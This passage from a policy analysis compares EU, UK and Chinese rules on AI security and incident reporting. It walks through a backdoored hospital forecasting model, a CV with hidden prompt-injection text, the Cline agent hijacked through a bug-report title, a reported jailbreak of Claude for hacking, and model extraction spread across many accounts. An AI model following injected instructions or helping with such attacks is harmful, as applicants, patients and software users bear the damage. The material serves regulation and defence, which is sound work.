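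Reports usually go to the national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The 2026 amendment makes an exception for systems that the AI Office supervises. If the developer of the language model had also built the recruitment tool, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information on to the national authority. The same applies if the tool is part of a very large online platform such as LinkedIn.

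Developers of models with systemic risk report incidents separately, under Article 55 of the AI Act. OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warns that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable.

### A poisoned model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital runs an installed program that predicts how many patients will arrive each night and how many nurses each ward needs. The manufacturer built it on a pre-trained model from a public website. Whoever uploaded that model had added a backdoor that makes it predict a quiet night when a certain code appears in the comments field of the hospital's online booking form. Somebody enters the code on a Friday, and on Saturday the emergency department has too few nurses and sends ambulances elsewhere.

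| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The manufacturer confirms that the model has a backdoor and that somebody has used it. The CRA clock starts. |
| Monday, 15:00 | The manufacturer tells the hospital how to switch the forecasts off. |
| Monday, 17:00 | The hospital connects the false forecast with Saturday's shortage. The NIS2 clock starts. |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The manufacturer's early warning to the CSIRT and ENISA is due. |
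| Tuesday, 17:00 | The hospital's early warning is due, including whether it suspects a malicious act. |
| Thursday, 09:00 | The manufacturer's fuller notice is due. |
| Thursday, 17:00 | The hospital's fuller notice is due, with a first assessment of the damage. |
| One month after Thursday | The hospital's final report is due. The manufacturer's is due 14 days after it has a fix or mitigation. |

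The system works fairly well here because two organisations report the attack independently, and authorities can warn other hospitals within days. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, though the CRA sets no deadline in hours. The GDPR adds a reporting duty only if the attack also exposed, altered or destroyed patient data. If the model file had contained a program that copied patient records, the hospital would have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

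The result is less certain if the manufacturer finds the backdoor before anyone uses it, because the vulnerability is then not "actively exploited". The manufacturer might still have to report a severe incident, which the CRA defines to include events that could undermine a product's ability to protect important functions or could introduce malicious code. Poisoned parameters are not obviously code, but staffing forecasts are surely an important function of this program, so a cautious manufacturer would report the backdoor.

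If the program read X-rays instead of predicting demand, it would be a medical device, which the CRA excludes. The manufacturer would have to report an incident only if it had led or might lead to serious harm to health, and would have up to 15 days to do so unless a shorter deadline applied. The manufacturer would therefore have longer to give warning than it does for the demand-prediction program, even though the X-ray program is used more directly in patient care. The hospital's own deadlines under NIS2 would stay the same.

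None of these reporting deadlines starts to run if nobody notices the backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned models can score as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so the hospital might mistake the effects of an attack for an ordinary forecasting error.

After a poisoned model is discovered, other manufacturers need to know whether they use it. The CRA will require manufacturers to keep a list of the software components in their products, but the requirement does not clearly extend to models and training data. In 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a shared vision for an AI version of this list, which would record both. If it also recorded which earlier model each model came from, the list would let a manufacturer find an affected product in minutes rather than weeks, though it could not reveal whether a model is poisoned. The G7 list is voluntary. In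 the Action Plan, the Commission promises to work with the G7 on standards and evaluation but does not mention the list.

### The manipulated recruitment tool

On a Wednesday in December 2026, a recruiter at a furniture maker opens the third-ranked CV, finds it unimpressive, and copies the text into an email to a colleague. The hidden sentence appears in the email at 11:00.

By 12:00 the company has found no clear duty to report. It makes furniture, a sector NIS2 does not cover. It uses the recruitment tool in a browser, so the CRA does not apply to the tool's provider either. Article 73 of the AI Act is probably not yet in effect.

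The GDPR might still require a report, which would be due by 11:00 on Saturday. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, among other things. An applicant's score is personal data, and the hidden sentence made it false, but the score was wrong from the start rather than altered later. A data protection authority could reasonably decide either way on whether this was a breach. If it was, the company would have to report it unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk, and the applicant who dropped to twenty-first place lost a chance of a job. A careful employer would at least record the incident and its reasons for not reporting it, but most would probably delete the application and tell no one.

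The answer changes if the tool is an installed program. The provider then has reliable evidence that somebody exploited a vulnerability without the employer's permission, which comes close to the CRA's definition of active exploitation. Once the employer tells the provider, the provider has 24 hours to warn the authorities. The duty is to report the vulnerability, so one report should cover every applicant who uses the same method. The deadline for the final report is harder to determine, because it falls 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. A provider can filter out white text within a day, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. It is sensible to treat the filter as the mitigation that starts the 14 days, since the final report might otherwise never fall due.

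In December 2027 the AI Act adds only a narrow reporting duty. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's wording requires the harm to happen, although OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the definition as also covering incidents that "may cause" it. The hidden sentence would probably not qualify, because losing an interview to a cheat is unfair but is not discrimination. An injection that made the tool mark down every woman on the list would probably qualify, because it would discriminate by sex.

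Article 26(5) will also require employers to tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider may never hear of a less serious attack, such as one manipulated CV, unless its contract requires customers to report it. Without a report, it would keep selling a tool with a weakness that a customer has already seen.

### Attacks that nobody has to report

The recruitment case shows a more general gap in the reporting rules. Most of them apply when a service stops, data leaks or a person is seriously harmed. An attack on integrity can avoid all of these triggers because the system keeps running and gives answers that look normal.

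| Attack | Why there may be no duty to report |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV, read by a browser-only tool | The CRA does not apply, and it is doubtful whether a false score is a data breach |
| Copying a model through its answers | The service keeps working and no personal data need leak |
| Evasion of a spam filter that only lets advertising through | The disruption is too small for NIS2 |
| Poisoned data that a developer finds before release | There is no product on the market yet and nobody has suffered harm |
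| Prompt injection that makes a shop's agent promise a false discount | The loss is small and falls on the shop |

Financial firms' reporting duties are similarly limited. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that firms already reporting under DORA would have to file a further report under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. An attack that quietly made a bank's credit model approve loans it should reject might not have to be reported under either law, because it might be neither a major IT incident nor a violation of anyone's rights.

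Companies can voluntarily report such cases, including near misses, under both NIS2 and the CRA. They have little reason to, since reporting takes time and may lead to an inspection.

Requiring a report for every attack would overwhelm authorities. At the rate in hireEZ's more recent data, an employer with 300,000 applications a year would receive about 300 CVs with hidden instructions, and authorities would learn almost nothing from the reports after the first ten. This justifies a narrower trigger for reporting, such as a new method that gets past a provider's defences, but it doesn't justify having no trigger. The Commission's position is weakest on this point, because full implementation of the existing laws would speed up the hospital's reports but would not create a clear duty to report the hidden sentence.

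### Two documented attacks

In the best-known recent case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in a large hacking campaign. The attackers first jailbroke Claude, getting round its restrictions by presenting it as a legitimate security tool. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, Claude then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the operation without human guidance.

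The attackers jailbroke the AI and then used it to break into organisations. Those organisations would normally report the intrusion, describing stolen passwords and copied files, but they might never learn that a jailbreak had made it possible. Only the model's developer, Anthropic, could see both the jailbreak and the intrusions, and the public knows about the jailbreak because Anthropic chose to publish it.

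The second case is closer to the recruitment tool. Cline, a maker of AI coding software, used an AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could post on its public project page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take control of the agent by putting an instruction in the title of a bug report, and could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan says Cline did not answer a private warning sent on 1 January 2026, so Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline quickly removed the agent but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On 17 February somebody used it to release an altered version of the program, which also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent with wide access to the user's computer. Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was online.

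As with the CV, the attack came in through a form that the company had invited strangers to fill in. The attack also shows what could go wrong with the AI tools that the Commission wants to offer to open-source projects. Today an attack like this on a product sold in the EU would probably be a severe incident under the CRA, because the attacker put unwanted software into the manufacturer's release channel. But Khan's unanswered warning in January would not have started the 24-hour deadline, which would start with the altered release or, at the earliest, with evidence that somebody had exploited the flaw.

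### What incident databases can show

Several public databases collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports that people submit, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps case studies of attacks on AI in its ATLAS collection, including some demonstrations by researchers. The EU Vulnerability Database, which ENISA runs, lists flaws in products rather than attacks.

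These collections are good evidence that a type of attack happens outside the laboratory, and they often include an explanation of how it worked. A provider can use them to decide what to test. They are poor evidence of how often attacks happen, because an attack enters a database only if somebody notices it and somebody publishes it. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed in a year, and victims notice 10% of them and publish 20% of those. The database gains 20 entries. If victims notice twice as many attacks, it gains 40, although the number of attacks has not changed. This makes a rise in recorded AI incidents very hard to interpret.

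Ordinary cybersecurity statistics have the same bias. ENISA based its *Threat Landscape 2025* on 4,875 incidents, 77% of which were attacks that flood a website with traffic. Activists who carry out such attacks usually publicise them, whereas an applicant who hides a sentence in a CV to manipulate an AI screening tool keeps it secret.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching hireEZ's CVs themselves instead of waiting for reports. Hardly any of the roughly 2,000 cases of hidden text they found would have reached a newspaper, and no EU reporting duty would clearly have revealed them. Regular checks of random samples would therefore measure this kind of attack much better than incident reports do. The provider of the recruitment tool could run these checks cheaply on its customers' applications, with proper protection for applicants' data, but no EU law specifically requires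 it to do so or to publish the results.

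## The UK's voluntary code, guidance and government testing

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15 of the AI Act. The government gives organisations advice on how to protect AI systems from attack and mostly lets them decide whether to follow it. A British company that sells the recruitment tool only in the UK therefore has no AI-specific security duty, though it can get more practical guidance than the AI Act offers. If it also sells the tool in the EU, it must comply with the AI Act like any other provider.

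### The 2025 code of practice

The main document is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each principle contains several provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. The code is voluntary, so even its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

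Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy it, Data Custodians control the data, and End-users work with the result. For the recruitment tool, the tool's provider and the company behind the language model are both Developers, the employer is a System Operator, and the recruiter is an End-user.

The job applicant has no clear place in this scheme. The code defines a fifth group, "affected entities", as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, but an applicant who loses an interview because of a ranking is directly affected. The definition looks like a drafting mistake. It matters little in practice, since the code does little for affected entities beyond recommending that companies support them after an incident.

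Unlike the AI Act, the code does not sort systems by risk. It covers all AI systems except those that academics build purely for research, so the same provisions apply to the provider of a spam filter or a customer-service agent as to the provider of the recruitment tool. The table lists the provisions that most directly concern attacks.

| Attack | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
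|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Document where public training data came from; re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Record the web address and the date of collection |
| Evasion | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour |
| Model extraction and other confidentiality attacks | Reduce attacks through the interface offered to customers, for example by limiting queries | Check that outputs do not let users reverse-engineer the model or its training data |
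| Prompt injection | Check and clean inputs; give the system only the permissions it needs | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system |

The last row is partly an interpretation, because the code names prompt injection only in its introduction. The recommendation in that row covers operators and End-users, so it clearly applies to a recruiter who jailbreaks the tool. Article 15 may not cover that recruiter. Read literally, the recommendation does not apply to the applicant, who is neither an operator nor an End-user.

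Some of the code's provisions are more specific than anything in Article 15. Developers should record the address and date of every page they collect, so that they can later check whether their training data included a page reported as poisoned. The code says developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". A developer that can't resolve a threat must also tell the System Operators, who must tell their End-users. The company behind the language model would therefore have to warn the recruitment tool's provider about prompt injection, and the employer would have to warn its recruiters.

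The code is weaker on how much risk may remain. System Operators choose their controls with regard to cost and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An employer willing to tolerate some unfair rankings of job applicants could comply with this provision while doing very little, even though the applicants bear the harm. Under the AI Act, the provider must weigh risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of its own risk tolerance.

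### One provision in the implementation guide

The government commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. It explains how to follow each provision in four scenarios. Provision 6.2, for example, requires a developer that offers customers an API (an interface through which other software can query a model) to reduce attacks through it, and the guide suggests three measures for doing so.

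| Scenario | Rate limits | Analysis of behaviour | API gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on another company's model | Yes, so that nobody can attack the underlying model through the app | Flag repeated calls with unusual input | If the app's own API is public |
| Fraud detector built on an open model | Yes | Watch for unusual numbers of high-risk queries | Log each request and authenticate users |
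| Large model sold through an API | A limit per user per minute | Look for sudden spikes in repetitive queries | For every API offered to customers |
| Small developer's open-access model | Not applicable | Give customers guidelines on monitoring | Not applicable |

It is easy to see why the guide combines these measures. Suppose a competitor needs a million answers to copy a model, and the developer allows each user 60 queries a minute. One account would need almost 12 days. Fifty accounts would need less than six hours, and none of them would break the limit. Only an analysis of what the accounts are asking could connect them. (The figures are invented. The guide itself leaves the limit as "X requests per minute".)

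Article 15 of the AI Act mentions "confidentiality attacks" but leaves the provider to decide how to address them. The British guide lists controls for developers to build and explains which ones suit their type of product, but it doesn't specify how strict any of them should be.

The guide is less helpful on the hidden sentence in the CV. Its advice on checking and cleaning inputs is that the chatbot's developer should sanitise "incoming user prompts" to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The hidden sentence arrives in a document rather than a typed prompt, and this advice does not mention white text or tiny print. The section on recovery plans is more useful. Sotiropoulos recommends having a way to disable automated responses while the developer restores a compromised chatbot. An employer could similarly hide the scores for a few days and have recruiters read the CVs themselves.

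### From British code to European standard

The UK government always intended the code to become an international standard. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that the government chose the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI is one of Europe's three recognised standards bodies, alongside CEN and CENELEC.

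| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | The government consults on a draft code with 12 principles |
| 31 January 2025 | It publishes the code with a thirteenth principle, on disposal |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | The text goes through ETSI's approval procedure for European standards |
| December 2025 | ETSI publishes it as a European standard, EN 304 223 |
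| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national standards bodies to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard |

The two ETSI documents differ mainly in status. CADE notes that national standards bodies formally reviewed and approved the European standard but not the specification. When the specification came out, ETSI (2025) counted 72 items under the 13 principles.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of the European standard, has almost the same provisions as the code, often word for word. It adds that, under the AI Act, Developers can be "providers" and System Operators can be "deployers". It keeps the code's odd definition of affected entities, and one passage still refers to "the voluntary Code".

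EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act or, it seems, any other EU law. It lacks the annex that harmonised standards normally include to link their provisions to legal requirements. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopted it with effect from 31 December 2025, and the catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under directives or regulations. A provider that follows the standard gets no presumption of conformity, although it could cite the standard in its technical file as evidence of good practice.

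ETSI went from specification to European standard in about eight months, while CEN and CENELEC have worked on prEN 18282 for years. ETSI had an easier task, because the British government gave it a finished text and no law dictated what the standard had to cover. A standard calling for developers to "withstand" attacks is also quicker to write than one that must help an authority decide whether developers have done so.

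ETSI's separate specification on how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Until it is ready, customers have no agreed way to check a company's claim to follow the standard. The British code should change little, since DSIT, the technology department that published it, promised only to bring it into line with ETSI's text (DSIT, 2025).

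### What the National Cyber Security Centre advises

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. It advises departments and companies but is not a regulator, according to its *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. In November 2023 the NCSC and foreign partners published guidelines on secure AI development. The guidelines are mainly for companies that use a model hosted by an organisation or reach one through an external API (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023), so they suit the recruitment tool's provider well.

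The NCSC's clearest statement on prompt injection is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the centre. In his example, which is almost the same as the recruitment tool, a candidate hides text in a CV to tell a language model to approve it for interview. David C understands why people compare the attack with SQL injection, as NIST's taxonomy does, but considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

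Developers can stop SQL injection almost completely with parameterised queries, which mark in advance which part is data so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model does not separate data from commands in this way, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be a poor choice for applications where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

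He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, somebody with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. The main defence is to use ordinary code to limit what the program can do. He quotes a rule that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For instance, an assistant should have no access to privileged tools while it reads emails from strangers.

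Under this rule, the recruitment tool's model should not set an applicant's score after reading their CV, because applicants have no right to set their own scores. The provider could instead use the model only to extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and have ordinary code calculate the score. A hidden instruction could still make the model report ten years of experience instead of two, but an applicant can already get that result by lying openly, and employers have ways to check such claims. However, the tool would lose much of the flexibility for which the provider chose a language model.

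David C also recommends marking untrusted text, training developers and logging enough to notice failed attempts. He warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Marking text may deter a casual attacker but not a skilled one, since Nasr and colleagues broke spotlighting, which is one such method.

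In 2026 the NCSC also published a paper that defines seven classes of adversarial attack and eight attacker goals. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists the classes. The second column below gives their likely equivalents in the terms used so far.

| NCSC class | Likely equivalent |
|---|---|
| Model characterisation | Reconnaissance, perhaps including model extraction |
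| Model inversion | Confidentiality attack on the training data |
| Training data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Malicious model training | Model poisoning during training, including backdoors |
| Model input manipulation | Evasion and probably prompt injection |
| Model artifact manipulation | Model poisoning by tampering with a finished model |
| Model hardware attacks | None |

The list goes further than Article 15(5) by naming attacks on the hardware that runs a model. The listed goals include extracting data, wasting the victim's resources and gaining wider access to its systems. A provider could plan its tests by asking, for each class of attack, which of these goals an attacker could reach. The NCSC concedes that many defences specific to machine learning are not yet mature or widely used. This is a reason to avoid very detailed legal requirements, but the law could still require the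 basic precautions that do work.

### The AI Security Institute's tests of safeguards

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute evaluates the most capable AI models, some of them before release. In January 2025 the government said its main concern was what these models can do, such as help with cyberattacks or escape human oversight. The institute also tests whether users can get round the models' safeguards.

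In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts tried to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, for biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

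This comparison is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking much harder when they try. It does not establish a trend, because it covers only two models and one of the subjects that developers guard most closely. Seven hours is about one working day for one expert, and if that expert publishes the jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work.

The result has little bearing on the recruitment tool, because training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does not teach it to ignore an instruction in a CV. The institute's other work is more relevant, including its part in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues and in the repeated prompt-injection competition. But the institute does not test ordinary business products, and a good result for a model is not a certification of the tools that other companies build on it.

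### The government's evidence for the code

Before consulting on the code, the UK government commissioned research on whether one was needed. In a 2024 survey of 350 businesses that used or planned to use AI, nearly half had no security practices specific to AI, though some of these may have had good general security that covered part of the risk. A separate risk assessment looked at vulnerabilities across the life of an AI system. The government reports that this assessment had already covered many of the risks that people raised in the consultation.

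The consultation itself drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. The table gives the results that matter most.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support a voluntary code that leads to a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Does the code give enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Would it have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
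| Do you agree with the government's analysis of the alternatives? | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |

The government relies heavily on the 80% figure, but it is weaker evidence for a voluntary approach than it looks. The question asked about the code and the plan for a global standard together, and did not ask people to choose between voluntary and binding rules. Some respondents wanted the requirements to become mandatory immediately, and others wanted them to become mandatory later. Respondents also chose to take part, so the result does not represent British business.

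The government also wrote in its response that "a majority" found the code detailed enough, when only 45% did. It still acted on the criticism and commissioned the implementation guide. Very few organisations gave cost figures, so neither the government nor its critics can say what following the code costs a small company.

The government does not appear to have published figures on how many organisations follow the code, or any evidence that those that do suffer fewer successful attacks. Its study of the market found a significant number of companies selling security services that match the code's provisions, but this shows only that help is available. Repeating the 2024 survey with a question about the code would be a cheap way to find out more.

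### What is binding in late 2026

British law covers attacks on AI mostly through general rules. The UK GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure, as the EU's version does. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 set security duties for operators of essential services and some digital services. Like NIS2, they regulate organisations rather than AI products.

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations. As introduced, the bill extends them to data centres, to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT and to suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It also requires a first report of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Many details depend on later regulations.

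The bill could apply to an AI system indirectly. For example, if a poisoned model disrupted a hospital, the hospital might have to report the disruption, and its IT contractor might have its own duties. But the bill sets no test for poisoning or prompt injection. Like NIS2, it also doesn't cover a furniture maker that uses the recruitment tool.

A separate AI law is still only planned. In January 2025 the UK government repeated a promise to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and to give the AI Security Institute a statutory basis. By December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. The bill would probably not help with the recruitment tool, because the 2025 promise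 concerned only frontier developers.

Recent announcements have the same focus. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) presented a "suite of measures" against the risks of increasingly powerful AI. In the news report *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Woollacott (2026) asks whether the pledges go far enough.

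### Whether a voluntary approach is enough

The best argument for a voluntary code is that nobody yet knows how to secure AI systems fully. A law that required the wrong defence could do harm for years, while the government can revise a code within months. Companies can also adopt the provisions that suit them without paying for a formal assessment, which matters most to small firms. Some respondents to the consultation agreed with the government that regulation would burden them. Because the code creates no legal liability, the government could apply it to every kind of AI system without companies fighting for exemptions, as they surely would have if it had been binding.

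Customers can supply some of the pressure that a voluntary code lacks. The code tells organisations to check their suppliers and recommends making sure that suppliers follow it too. The guide suggests asking suppliers for evidence. A large employer could refuse to buy a recruitment tool from a company that had none, and the government could do the same in its own contracts, as some respondents proposed. This works only if the customer cares about the attack. An employer wants good candidates, so it has some reason to care about manipulated rankings, but much less than an honest applicant who loses an interview because of them and has no contract through which to apply pressure.

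The voluntary approach is weakest when an attack harms somebody other than the system's provider. In that case, the companies most likely to follow the code are the careful ones, which need it least. If a careless provider ignores the code, no authority can use it to order changes to the system or fine the provider.

The British government has turned part of a voluntary code into law before. In 2018 it published a code with 13 guidelines for the security of smart devices such as cameras and toys. ETSI based a European standard on it in 2020, and in April 2024 three of its guidelines became legal requirements: no universal default passwords, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and a clear statement of how long the product will get security updates.

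The AI code has gone through the first two steps faster, but the third would be harder. An inspector can check a camera's default password in a minute. A few of the AI code's provisions are nearly as easy to check, such as publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, logging what a system does and recording where training data came from. Parliament could make these compulsory without waiting for a solution to prompt injection. The requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much less suitable as a legal requirement, because a court would have to decide how much resistance is enough, which Article 15 also leaves open.

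## China's filing rules, national standards and cybersecurity law

Unlike the EU and the UK, China has an AI security standard with numerical pass marks. It specifies how many test questions the provider of a public chatbot needs, how many answers may fail and how often the model should refuse to answer. Nearly all these figures concern the content a model produces. For attacks on the model, the standard specifies protective measures and records but no numerical threshold.

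### How binding each layer is

| Layer | Main instruments | Binding? | What it adds on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) | General duties to keep out intruders, fix vulnerabilities and report incidents |
| Protection scheme | Graded protection of networks | Yes, under Article 23 of the law | Protection that increases with the harm an attack could do |
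| Government rules | Algorithm recommendation provisions (2022), generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, for the services they cover | A security assessment and a filing |
| National standards | GB/T 45654, GB/T 42888 | No; the "T" marks a recommended standard | Test methods and pass marks |
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | A list of risks and suggested countermeasures |

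The Cybersecurity Law obliges companies to follow the mandatory requirements of national standards. Neither AI standard is mandatory, so a company doesn't break that law merely by missing a pass mark. The standards matter because of the filing process. GB/T 45654 is partly meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that ignored it would have to convince the authorities in some other way. Harmonised standards in the EU play a similar role, but following them also gives a formal presumption of conformity.

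GB/T 45654 developed from a February 2024 technical document. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University pointed out in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, a policy note on algorithm assessment, that the document was not mandatory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. Jia still considered it an important start, because no national body had previously set out what an assessment of algorithm security should examine.

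The AI Safety Governance Framework is the least binding of China's measures. Chinese experts published version 2.0 in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It covers adversarial attacks and poisoning among many other risks, but companies don't have to file anything under it.

### What the Cybersecurity Law requires

China's Cybersecurity Law had not been amended since it took effect in 2017, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported that the amendment increased fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added its first article on AI.

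The new Article 20 does little about attacks on AI. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, describes the amendments as supporting both AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI. The second aim appears only in a clause under which the state "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", in a sentence that also covers basic research, computing power and ethics. A separate paragraph supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. These provisions are addressed to the state, so they place no new duty on companies that sell AI systems.

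The law's older articles are more useful. Article 23 requires network operators to prevent unauthorised access, to stop others from leaking, stealing or tampering with data, and to keep network logs for at least six months. The graded protection scheme ranks systems from 1 to 5 by the damage a successful attack would do. A system belongs in rank 1 if an attack would harm only the interests of individuals or organisations, or in rank 2 if that harm would be severe. Rank 5 is for exceptionally severe threats to national security. A recruitment tool would probably rank low, since manipulated hiring would harm applicants and employers but pose little threat to national security.

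Poisoning fits Article 23 fairly well, because an attacker who alters stored training data has tampered with it. The hidden sentence in the CV fits Article 23 as badly as it fits the Cyber Resilience Act, because the applicant alters nothing that belongs to the employer.

Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a vulnerability in its product to act immediately, inform users and report it. If a model's tendency to follow injected text counts as a vulnerability, a filter for invisible text would presumably be enough as a first step, as under the CRA.

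Unlike the AI Act, the Cybersecurity Law also applies to attackers. Article 29 forbids anyone to interfere with the normal functioning of other people's networks. Even if the interference is not a crime, the police can detain the offender for up to five days and impose a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000, with heavier penalties in more serious cases. A job applicant who hides white text in a CV might escape punishment, because it is doubtful whether the text "interferes" with a network that keeps running normally.

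The RMB 10 million maximum is for exceptional cases, such as an operator's breach that leads to the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions. An ordinary operator that neglects its duties faces a warning and may be fined RMB 10,000 to 50,000. If it refuses to correct the problem or its neglect causes harm, the fine rises to between RMB 50,000 and 500,000, which is still a small sum for a large AI developer.

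### Who has to assess and file

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services are the rules that apply most directly to AI products. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the measures govern these services directly, while the technical requirements, which were still in draft when it was written, add practical detail.

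Article 17 of the measures requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. *“算”无遗“策”*, Pan Kaiwen's 2024 commentary on algorithm compliance, explains that a 2018 rule includes forums, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs among such services. The rule also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to act. Pan adds that the provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else.

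The filing follows the algorithm recommendation provisions, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, note that the final version gave more government bodies a role alongside the CAC. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to publish. A change to the service can require a new filing.

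The recruitment tool would probably not be subject to either duty. The measures do not apply to a company that offers no generative AI service to the public in China, and the tool serves employers. Even if an authority regarded employers as part of the public, people cannot use a ranked list of applicants to express opinions. A general chatbot with millions of users is much more likely to have to file.

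China's priorities are therefore almost the reverse of the AI Act's. The EU applies its strictest product rules to the recruitment tool and mainly transparency duties to an ordinary chatbot. China pays closer attention to the chatbot because it can influence what many people read and think.

### The figures in GB/T 45654

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard, points out that the Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean "safety" or "security". CSET mostly chose "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

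The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical information. The standard's term for the first 29 is "illegal and unhealthy information".

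| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No number given | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Main text |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Annex |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Annex |
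| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | Annex |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused | Annex |

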